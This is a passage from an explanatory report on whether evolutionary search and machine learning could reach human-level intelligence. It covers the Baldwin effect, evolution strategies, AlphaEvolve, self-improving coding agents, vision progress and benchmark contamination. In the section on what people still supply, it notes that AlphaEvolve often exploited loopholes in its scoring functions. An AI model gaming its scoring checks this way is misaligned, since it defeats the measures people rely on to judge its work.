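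The search could also need more computation than these totals, because they all cover only nervous systems. Animals evolved in a physical world, which a search would have to simulate. In *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra*, Nuño Sempere argues that simulating an adequate environment might take so much computation that Cotra's figure is not a safe upper limit. Shulman and Bostrom expect an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning to work better than a faithful copy of nature. That is plausible for abstract reasoning but less so for physical skills, because a crude simulation rewards tricks that fail in reality.

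### Were we lucky?

Step 2 may also be wrong because of an *observation selection effect*, meaning that people can only observe a history that led to people. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one planet in $10^{1000}$, the inhabitants of any planet where it does evolve will find that evolution produced them. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not straightforwardly show that it was likely to succeed.

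Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Imagine two equally plausible theories about a universe with 1,000 living planets. On the first, intelligence arises on 100 planets, and on the second it arises on one. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, we reason as if we were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. On either theory, every observer comes from a planet where intelligence arose, so the odds stay even. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, a theory gains weight in proportion to how many observers it predicts, which favours the first theory by 100 to 1. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the second assumption supports the view that intelligence evolves easily with almost no need for fossil evidence, and that some people find this objectionable.

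The timing of evolutionary steps on Earth is weaker evidence of how hard they were than one might expect. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that a very unlikely step will look much easier to those who come after it. Suppose a step takes a trillion years on average, but planets stay habitable for only 5 billion. On the few planets where it happens in time, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in those 5 billion years, so it happens after 2.5 billion on average. Observers there would probably guess that the step was about 400 times easier than it really was.

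Convergent evolution is better evidence, because our existence did not depend on it. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was something like a flatworm and lived more than 500 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants have since become intelligent along separate paths. If getting from that ancestor to the intelligence of an octopus took a one-in-a-million accident, we would expect to find that much intelligence only in our own lineage.

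In a set of lecture slides, Shulman gave three possible readings of this evidence. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve once a simple nervous system exists. The hard step may instead come later, between the level of a chimpanzee or crow and that of a person. Or the shared ancestor may already have had an exceptionally lucky brain design that was easy to extend.

Zador says there is no sign that human brains use any fundamental biological principle that mouse brains lack, which is some evidence against a late hard step. Still, a difference can be hard to evolve without involving a new principle. The lucky ancestor is harder to rule out, since every intelligent animal on Earth descends from it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, but that it excludes many specific versions of that idea and so should raise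 our confidence in human-level AI.

If evolution was extraordinarily lucky, a simulated evolution using $10^{41}$ FLOP would almost certainly fail. Engineers who can study the design evolution found are in a better position because they don't need the same luck.

### Can human text stand in for evolution?

Before a language model learns to answer questions or follow instructions, it goes through *pretraining*, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in a 2025 podcast interview that pretraining is a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Animals are born with a great deal already in their brains, and pretraining gives a network a comparable starting point for later learning.

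Zador had made a similar comparison in 2019. In animals, evolution shapes the learner over generations, and learning shapes the individual within each lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so he thought "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". On this reading, it is partly unfair to compare the huge number of words a model is trained on with the far smaller number a child hears, because the child's total leaves out what evolution had already built into her genes.

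Like evolved animals, pretrained models can pick up new tasks from very little material. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that most of the benefit in such tests comes from the translated examples and little from the grammatical explanations. Even so, a network with random weights could learn almost nothing from 400 sentences.

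The comparison between evolution and pretraining fails on both the amount and the kind of information passed to the learner. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, stored at 16 bits per weight, takes up about $10^{12}$ bits, nearly 190 times the capacity of the human genome. Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, which favours general rules, whereas pretraining also stores football results and the plots of novels. Karpathy himself distinguishes the knowledge a model picks up from the general problem-solving ability it develops alongside, and he suspects that too much knowledge gets in the way.

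Text also leaves out much of what evolution worked on longest. A colt can walk within hours of birth, but a robot couldn't gain that ability by reading about legs. Pretraining doesn't supply anything like the rat's craving for salt either. A pretrained model predicts what people would write, including about being hungry, and its developers have to add rewards afterwards if they want it to pursue goals.

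The biggest difference is that evolution started with no examples of intelligent behaviour to copy, while a language model starts with trillions of words written by people whose brains had already evolved. Pretraining therefore takes far less compute than $10^{41}$ FLOP, but its success would also prove less. If human brains depend on some unknown mechanism, people's writing would still record its results, and a machine without the mechanism might learn to reproduce them. Matching human performance in this way would not show that learning, inference and evolutionary search could have reached human intelligence without humans to imitate.

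## What does evolutionary search add when it is combined with learning?

Natural evolution had no human text to start from, but for much of its history it acted on animals that could learn. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued in 1896 that learning can affect how a species evolves, even though what an animal learns dies with it. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated this *Baldwin effect* in a small simulation.

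### Twenty connections

Their imaginary organism has 20 possible connections in its brain, and only one of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ arrangements is useful. Suppose the useful one has all 20 connections. An organism with 19 of them does no better than an organism with none, so selection can't favor any organism over another until one is born with all 20. A population of 1,000 would try at most 50,000 arrangements in 50 generations, about 5% of the total.

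Hinton and Nowlan gave each connection a gene with three possible forms. A 1 makes the connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a question mark leaves the decision to learning. Turney, in *How to Shift Bias*, gives the details. In the first generation half the genes are question marks, a quarter are 1s and a quarter are 0s. Each organism makes up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided connections and stops if it hits on the right arrangement. If that takes $i$ guesses, its fitness is

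$$F = 1 + 19\,\frac{1000 - i}{1000}$$

An organism born with everything right scores 20, and one that never succeeds scores 1. Fitter organisms have more children, who inherit their parents' original genes but nothing their parents learned.

The formula gives these averages for organisms whose other genes are all correct:

| Connections left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
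| 5 | 19.4 |
| 0 | 20 |

Each extra correct gene halves the number of combinations left to guess, so learning gives value to a "partial, and otherwise useless, subset of the required genes" (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*). About three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong gene, and selection can start with them. In the simulation, the 0s soon disappeared, and after 50 generations a typical organism had eleven 1s, nine question marks and a fitness of about 11.6.

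The question marks then declined slowly, because replacing the last five with correct genes raises fitness only from 19.4 to 20. Turney describes the whole process as a shift from a weak inductive bias to a strong one. Learning comes first, and instinct gradually replaces it if the environment stays the same. Evolution could have supplied some of a child's biases this way.

Hinton and Nowlan also reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They thought that mating would break up the right combination as soon as it appeared. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this is wrong. Only about one in 19 matings between a perfect organism and a random partner produces a perfect child. But a perfect organism is 20 times as fit as the others, so it has slightly more than one perfect child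 on average, even counting only half of its matings. In 14 of 100 runs without learning, the right genes took over a population of 1,000 within 150 generations. With 100,000 organisms, this took an average of 28 generations.

Learning also took a lot of computation in the original simulation. With 1,000 organisms making up to 1,000 guesses each, a generation could try a million combinations, about as many as exist. Santos and colleagues calculate that one extra organism was equivalent to about ten guesses. This strongly favors learning in animals, since a guess may take seconds and raising another animal takes months or years. On a computer where a guess and an extra organism take the same amount of computation, learning by random guessing would be wasteful. But learning is usually better than random guessing, and Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that a more sophisticated procedure such as backpropagation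 would make the effect stronger.

They also admitted that their organism has to recognise the right arrangement when it finds it. It could not learn without some inborn way of telling success from failure.

### Estimating a slope by trial and error

Engineers can also use random variation to train a network's weights directly. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method, called an *evolution strategy*. The computer makes many copies of a network, changes all the weights in each copy at random, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

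$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n\,\epsilon_n$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_n$ for the random changes in copy $n$, $z_n$ for how far that copy's score is above or below average, $N$ for the number of copies and $\alpha$ for a step size.

The neuron from the start of this report had inputs of 1 and 2, weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and an output of 0.7 where the right answer was 1. We can make four copies of it and score each one by minus its squared error.

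| Change to the two weights | Output | Score | Score relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1, +0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | +0.14 |
| +0.1, −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| −0.1, +0.1 | 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| −0.1, −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.22 |

Multiplying each change by the number in the last column and adding the results gives 0.024 for the first weight and 0.048 for the second. The ordinary weight rule moved them in the same direction, by 0.03 and 0.06. When the changes are drawn at random, the match is only approximate. Because the method combines the whole population into one estimated direction, it lies between gradient descent and strict evolutionary search.

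The two methods need different information. Backpropagation needs to know every operation inside the network and how steeply each one responds to its inputs. An evolution strategy needs only the final scores. It pays for this in accuracy, because each copy yields a single number, while backpropagation gets a correction for every weight at roughly the cost of running the network three times. If the score changes smoothly, $N$ random changes to $d$ weights give an estimate whose agreement with the true direction is about

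$$\cos\phi \approx \sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}}$$

where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For a million weights and 1,000 copies this is 0.03. To keep the estimate equally accurate, the number of copies has to grow in proportion to the number of weights.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to adjust every weight in large language models with billions of weights, using only about 30 copies per step. Most researchers had believed, in line with the reasoning above, that the method was useless for such models. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that directly evolving all the weights beat GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, at a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic. According to *Beyond the Best Guess*, the method is competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including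 mathematical reasoning.

The likely explanation is that these models had already been pretrained. If a trained network can improve in a great many ways, a very rough estimate of the best direction is enough. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* fits this explanation, because it found that pretraining itself needs large populations. Evolution strategies need little compute to improve language models after gradient descent has done most of the training.

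They are most useful where backpropagation has no gradient to follow. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives an example. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Mongolia and then, in a separate conversation, ask whether it knows the capital of Mongolia. We want the second answer to be true of the first, but standard backpropagation treats the two conversations as unrelated examples. An evolution strategy can simply score the pair. (Reinforcement learning could probably use such a score too, since it also learns from sampled behaviour.)

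A goal can also be *deceptive*, meaning that apparent progress towards it leads to a dead end. In 2011 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze where the direct route towards the exit ended in a trap. Only 3 of 40 runs succeeded when they selected robots for getting close to the exit, compared with 39 of 40 when they selected robots for ending up somewhere new. So selection doesn't protect against deception if it rewards the wrong thing. It helped to keep a varied population, including robots that seemed to be going the wrong way.

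### Programs that breed programs

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs and uses language models to produce the mutations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

1. A person provides a starting program and a scoring function, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a number.
2. The system picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, along with a few others for inspiration.
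3. A language model reads them, with their scores, and proposes changes to the parent.
4. The scoring function tests the new program.
5. The program goes into the store with its score, and the loop returns to step 2.

The rules for managing the store favour high scores but also preserve variety, partly by keeping separate populations, as if on different islands.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's procedure for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or tables of numbers, which takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers. The method taught in school takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 49. Earlier methods that took fewer than 49 don't work when the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's does, so its 2% saving over Strassen's method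 compounds as the matrices get larger. For matrices with about a million rows, it would need 19% fewer multiplications.

| Task | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix | 93 | 90 |
| Spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 |

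Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%, though some of the improvements were tiny (see the last row of the table). Google also uses several of the evolved programs. One recovers computing capacity that would otherwise go unused, equal to 0.7% of the total in Google's data centres, and another cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%.

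In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication procedures by gradient descent, rather than evolving the procedures directly. It rewrote the program's optimiser, error function and starting values. As in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, selection acted on a learner according to the results of its learning.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) report a later, larger trial of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They found it very good at results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but where nobody had yet spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

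### How much of this is due to selection?

Evolution helped the language model find better programs in a test by Novikov and colleagues. A version that kept asking the model to improve the original program, without building on its own results, did clearly worse on both the matrix problem and the sphere problem with the same amount of computing. Versions of the matrix search that used only a small language model also did clearly worse. However, the developers ran these tests themselves, on two tasks, with three runs of each version.

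A later study, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), compared two simple methods with popular evolutionary systems and found less support for elaborate selection. On mathematical bounds, simple and complex methods did about equally well when they searched the same space of programs, and enlarging that space helped all of them. When the task was to design software agents, the scores were so noisy that every automated search picked designs that performed worse than a simple majority vote.

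The source of the mutations also matters, though perhaps less than one would expect. Georgiev and colleagues found that a much cheaper language model needed about twice as many attempts on one fairly easy problem, but was still the cheapest way to beat the published record. Adding a weaker model to the mix sometimes helped, probably because it increased variety. In *ELMER* (2026), a language model that described each mutation in words produced programs that averaged 0.45 on new tests, compared with 0.35 for programs mutated directly in their code, but the gain in search efficiency was modest.

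I take this to mean selection adds something to a language model, because it lets good partial results accumulate. How much it adds depends on the task and on how much of the answer people already built into the search space.

### Searching for better learners

For the sufficiency claim, a way of learning is the most interesting thing a search could find. People invented temporal-difference learning, the algorithm that fitted the dopamine neurons. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement found by a machine. A separate network, the meta-network, determined how a population of game-playing agents changed after each experience, and the system adjusted the meta-network so that the agents learned better. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, reports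 that the resulting rule beat earlier human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked in games it had not been developed on.

This system used a population of agents but did not breed them. Gradient descent adjusted the meta-network, so the result shows that learning can improve learning but provides little evidence about selection. Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes a search that did use mutation and selection. It kept about 300 candidate learning rules, and good ones appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days. That search started with rules people had written, but when started from scratch on simple tasks, the method rediscovered temporal-difference learning.

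In 2020, Esteban Real and three colleagues at Google built AutoML-Zero, a system that began with empty programs and mutated them at random, using only basic mathematical operations. On simple image-classification tasks, it evolved a small two-layer neural network and the backpropagation to train it.

Other systems apply selection to whole software agents. The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) starts with one coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that lets it edit files and run tests. The agent edits its own code to produce offspring. Every offspring that still runs and can edit code goes into an archive, and later generations can branch from any agent in the archive. In the experiments, the share of real software faults that the best agent could fix rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model stayed the same.

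*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys the successors. To address the problem of deceptive goals, the Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their whole line of descendants does, since an agent that scores well itself may have poor offspring. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a successor to AlphaEvolve, uses models that anyone can download and matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

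### What people still supply

One objection is that people did the hardest parts. They chose the problems and wrote the scoring functions, and human knowledge shaped every mutation because the language models learned from human code and mathematics.

Good evidence supports the objection. One of the 67 problems asks for the smallest set of points in a $q \times q$ grid that satisfies a condition about lines. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to about $q \log q$. When the researchers told it that leaving out about $q^{1.5}$ was possible, without explaining how, it immediately began to find sets that good. Experts in a problem always got better results than other users. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes specialists who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. When the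 scoring function had a loophole, the system often exploited it.

The part of the objection about knowledge is right about AlphaEvolve but much weaker against AutoML-Zero, which had no language model and no examples of learning algorithms to copy. People chose its basic operations and tasks, but blind variation and selection produced the learning algorithms. This partly answers the question that Turing's child machine raised, whether an engineer's intelligence only speeds up the search or adds something that search could not supply. It only speeds up the search for a small network trained by backpropagation, but nobody knows whether the same is true for anything as difficult as a large language model. One could find out more by repeating AlphaEvolve's experiments with language models trained on less and less mathematics and counting how many more mutations they needed.

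The scoring function is a more serious problem. In mathematics it can contain little information about the solution, because one can count multiplications without knowing how to reduce them. But few human abilities have such a test, and nobody can write a function that scores a program for good judgment or for being an interesting friend. Even in mathematics, Google Research's *AI as a research partner* explains that a discovery by AI needs either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify it.

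Evolution had no such function either. It selected animals only by whether they survived and reproduced, and this eventually produced hunger, curiosity and the other inborn rewards by which an animal can judge how it is doing from moment to moment. In Hinton and Nowlan's terms, evolution had to produce the ability to recognise success as well as the ability to learn. In the systems described so far, people supply the measure of success. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change how it selects parents or what counts as a good agent.

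### Evolution without a target

Researchers in *open-ended evolution* try to build systems that keep producing new and more complex things without a fixed goal. The classic example is Tom Ray's Tierra, where parasites evolved although nobody had written a score that rewarded parasitism. But Tierra and its successors tend to stop producing new kinds of organism after a while.

In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues built POET, a system that generates its own tasks. It evolves obstacle courses while simulated walkers learn to cross them through an evolution strategy, and it keeps courses that are neither too easy nor too hard. POET can also transfer walkers between courses, and some became good at a difficult course only because their ancestors had trained on a different one. Training directly on the hardest courses failed. POET therefore created its own curriculum, but it used only a few types of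 obstacle that its designers had defined, and it produced only better walking.

Such a system would support the sufficiency claim without borrowing from people only if it started with simple learners and no human text, evolved its own rewards, and developed abilities that its designers had not built into the tasks, such as planning or communication. No system has come close. As Brooks's four explanations suggest, this failure is hard to interpret, because the artificial worlds may be too small and simple, or open-ended evolution may depend on a principle that nobody has formulated. The first explanation would gain support if larger and richer worlds kept producing novelties for longer, while the second would become more likely if they stalled just as early.

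## Which human abilities have trained machines matched, and which not?

Computer vision once seemed as stuck as open-ended evolution does now. In 2001 Brooks thought that recognising objects, separating them from their background and reading facial expressions might all depend on undiscovered mathematics. Trained networks have since acquired most of these abilities, so we can check what computer vision was missing in 2001.

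### How vision improved

The breakthrough in object recognition came in 2012, in a contest on the ImageNet photographs. Each program got five guesses at what a picture showed, out of 1,000 categories. A convolutional network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton missed 15.3% of the time, and the runner-up missed 26.2%. Most of the winning network's design was old. Kunihiko Fukushima had described a layered network of local pattern detectors in 1980, and backpropagation had been well known since 1986. The scale was new. The network had eight layers and trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards for about six days.

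That training took roughly $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. A 2001 workstation, running about a billion operations a second, would have needed about sixteen years to do it, so nobody could have found these settings by chance when Brooks was writing.

Extra layers alone would not have been enough. Brooks's later essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, from 2018, describes the neurons that were standard in the 1980s. They squeeze their total into an output $f$ between 0 and 1, and the slope of this response is $f(1-f)$, which is never more than 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope at every layer. With weights of about 1, ten layers therefore shrink a correction to at most

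$$(1/4)^{10} \approx 10^{-6}$$

of its original size, and the early layers hardly learn. The 2012 network used neurons that output the total itself when it is positive, which gives a slope of 1. Then depth caused a new problem. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues found that a network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on its own training pictures. They changed each block of layers to compute $x + F(x)$ instead of $F(x)$, so that a block with nothing useful to add could leave its input $x$ alone. A group of such networks, up to 152 layers deep, missed only 3.6% on ImageNet. Andrej Karpathy, who had practised the task and then tested himself, missed 5.1%.

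These scores overstated how well networks recognised objects in general. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues photographed household objects from unusual angles and in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on their backs, and the accuracy of leading networks fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Training on more varied data prevented much of this drop. In 2021 OpenAI trained a network called CLIP on 400 million pictures and their captions. CLIP and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet, but on Barbu's photographs CLIP scored 72% and the older network 33%.

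More data also helped machines separate objects from their background. Meta trained its Segment Anything model (2023) on 1.1 billion outlines in 11 million pictures. People drew or corrected the first outlines, and the model then produced almost all the others. Facial expressions are harder to judge. In AffectNet, a large collection of photographs, two people who labelled the same face agreed only 61% of the time, and recent networks agree with the labels about as often. But people reading a friend's face can also use what they know the friend has just heard, and still photographs don't test this ability.

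Brooks also predicted, correctly, that even a computer with the processing power of a brain would not play the board game Go well by brute-force search alone. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one trained network to pick promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. Its search method, which samples possible continuations instead of examining them all, dated only from 2006.

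Fixing the problems in Brooks's first three explanations (wrong settings, too little complexity, too little computing power) therefore accounts for most of this progress, and fixing only one would have achieved little. Engineers also needed several small inventions, but nothing comparable to calculus. New mathematics may still be necessary to *explain* the networks, because nobody has a full theory of why they do so well on pictures they have never seen. In the 2018 essay, Brooks suspected that human-level AI would still take hundreds of years.

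### Research mathematics and games without instructions

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems collected by Epoch AI. Each might take a specialist weeks, and a computer can check the answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). The two scores are hard to compare exactly, since a faulty answer key marks right answers wrong, but the correction could explain only a small part of the rise. A correct final answer is also weaker evidence than a proof, because a model may guess a pattern it can't justify.

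ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation ARC Prize, tests how well a player copes with something unfamiliar. Its two predecessors were closer to the coloured-grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, which come with worked examples. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal, so the player has to act to learn anything. For example, a player might find out by trial that one key moves a square, that the square changes colour when it crosses a certain patch, and that the level ends when it reaches a door of the same colour. People can solve every game, but in March 2026 the best model scored 0.50%.

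ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the *harness*, the software that shows the game to the model and sends back its moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it grows long.

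| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

On the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. When the model could keep its reasoning, how much effort it used made almost no difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the two settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

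The Standard harness is better for ranking models, because every developer's model gets the same treatment. The other harness seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't lose her train of thought after each move, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games.

Astra used fewer moves than the median person tested on 96% of levels. ARC Prize also observed that it wrote down the workings of a game as logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. This is relevant to the dispute between Hasson, who thinks dense experience is enough, and Lake, who thinks people build models of the world from reusable parts. Astra learned to build such models by fitting an enormous amount of data.

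### Had the machines seen the answers?

Landgrebe and Smith argue that high scores are poor evidence of ability because of *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith add that when experimenters hid wrong options in multiple-choice questions from the models, some models could guess them, which is difficult to explain unless they had seen the questions before.

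Memorised solutions raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, but many of its flawed tests rejected working programs, which lowers scores. Doubts about the test had already arisen in 2025, when leading models scored about 23% on a newer version built partly from private code, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith accept that some of this drop is due to harder tasks. A popular ranking of models changed its method in October 2026. According to *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny, the ranking adopted many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, and Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. As with the SWE-bench drop, the cause is uncertain, because these models may have memorised the old tasks or may be worse at ambiguous ones.

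FrontierMath permits a cleaner test of whether memorised answers explain the scores. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had the solutions to 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If memorisation explained the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20.

A model cannot have memorised the solution to a problem that nobody had solved. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a particular function equals zero, which determines much about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check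 every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different languages had accepted it.

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is evidence of what a mathematician and a machine can do together. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that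 no human yet fully understands the proof. Claude could not have read the argument beforehand, though it had surely read many of its ingredients, as any mathematician would have.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests whose material is hidden during training and continually renewed, because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, that reason is already false, since the Riemann proof is such a sequence. A more charitable reading is that machines cannot cope with unfamiliar *kinds* of situation. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing that, but Landgrebe and Smith's paper, dated October 2026, does not discuss it. They could object that developers had six months to practise on the public games and that the hidden games have the same format. But a system that practises on some games and then handles others with different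 rules is adapting to new situations, at least within that format.

As evidence of failure, skeptics cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models broke down on long versions of puzzles. Critics of the paper soon pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were marked wrong for not solving them.

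Landgrebe and Smith concede that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis, and that models keep improving on tests designed to resist contamination. Their criticism of benchmarks is a good reason to distrust particular scores, especially on old public tests, but it can't explain away the best results of 2026.

### What machines still do badly

People get better at a new job as they gain experience. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so whatever it learns on the job has to fit into its notes or the record of its work. Of the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, the one that let the model keep its reasoning as well as its notes had a best score 37 points higher, which gives a rough measure of how much depends on that record. Both scores concern learning within a single game, which provides far less experience than an employee gains over months.

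If training continues, new material also tends to overwrite what a network already knows. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues found that a network can also lose the ability to learn. They trained one on thousands of small tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. It scored as much as 89% on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no middle layers. When they kept replacing a few of the least useful neurons with new random ones, the network went on learning. This adds random variation and selection to gradient descent, so a combination of two of the three methods kept the network learning when gradient descent alone could not.

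Reliability is another weakness. AA-AnalystAgent asks a model to answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its success rate on a single attempt would be

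$$0.625^{1/5} \approx 0.91$$

Errors build up in longer work. Yann LeCun has often argued that if a model goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step, its chance of getting through $n$ steps correctly is $(1-e)^n$. With an error rate of 1%, that is 61% for 50 steps and less than 1% for 500. The formula assumes that nobody notices and corrects mistakes. On that assumption, even one error per ten million lines would leave the Riemann proof only an 18% chance of being correct. Lean rejects faulty steps, so whoever writes the proof can find and repair them. Office work rarely has such a checker, and models are not yet good at telling when they don't know something. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model scored 54, on a scale from −100 to 100, on a test of factual recall and made-up answers.

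Physical skill depends heavily on the setting. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96% success. A production line repeats much the same task all day. In an unfamiliar kitchen, a robot with the same success rate would have about a one-in-three chance of clearing away 25 objects without a mistake. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a robotics test in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but that test is a research preview that compares language models and doesn't measure how well a robot does housework.

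The evidence from homes is slightly older and less impressive. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR challenge, which simulates 50 household chores, the winning system earned 26% of the available credit, including partial credit for unfinished chores. That same year, the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot model, π0.5, in real homes that were not in its training data. The model did better when trained on data from more homes, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test home itself.

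In Go, FrontierMath, Lean proofs and ARC-AGI-3, a computer can check quickly and with little computation whether an attempt succeeded, so a system can practise millions of times without a person watching. Systems can't practise months of office work or tasks in a stranger's kitchen this way. This difference may explain much of the unevenness in machines' abilities without assuming that a principle is missing.

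### What researchers think is missing

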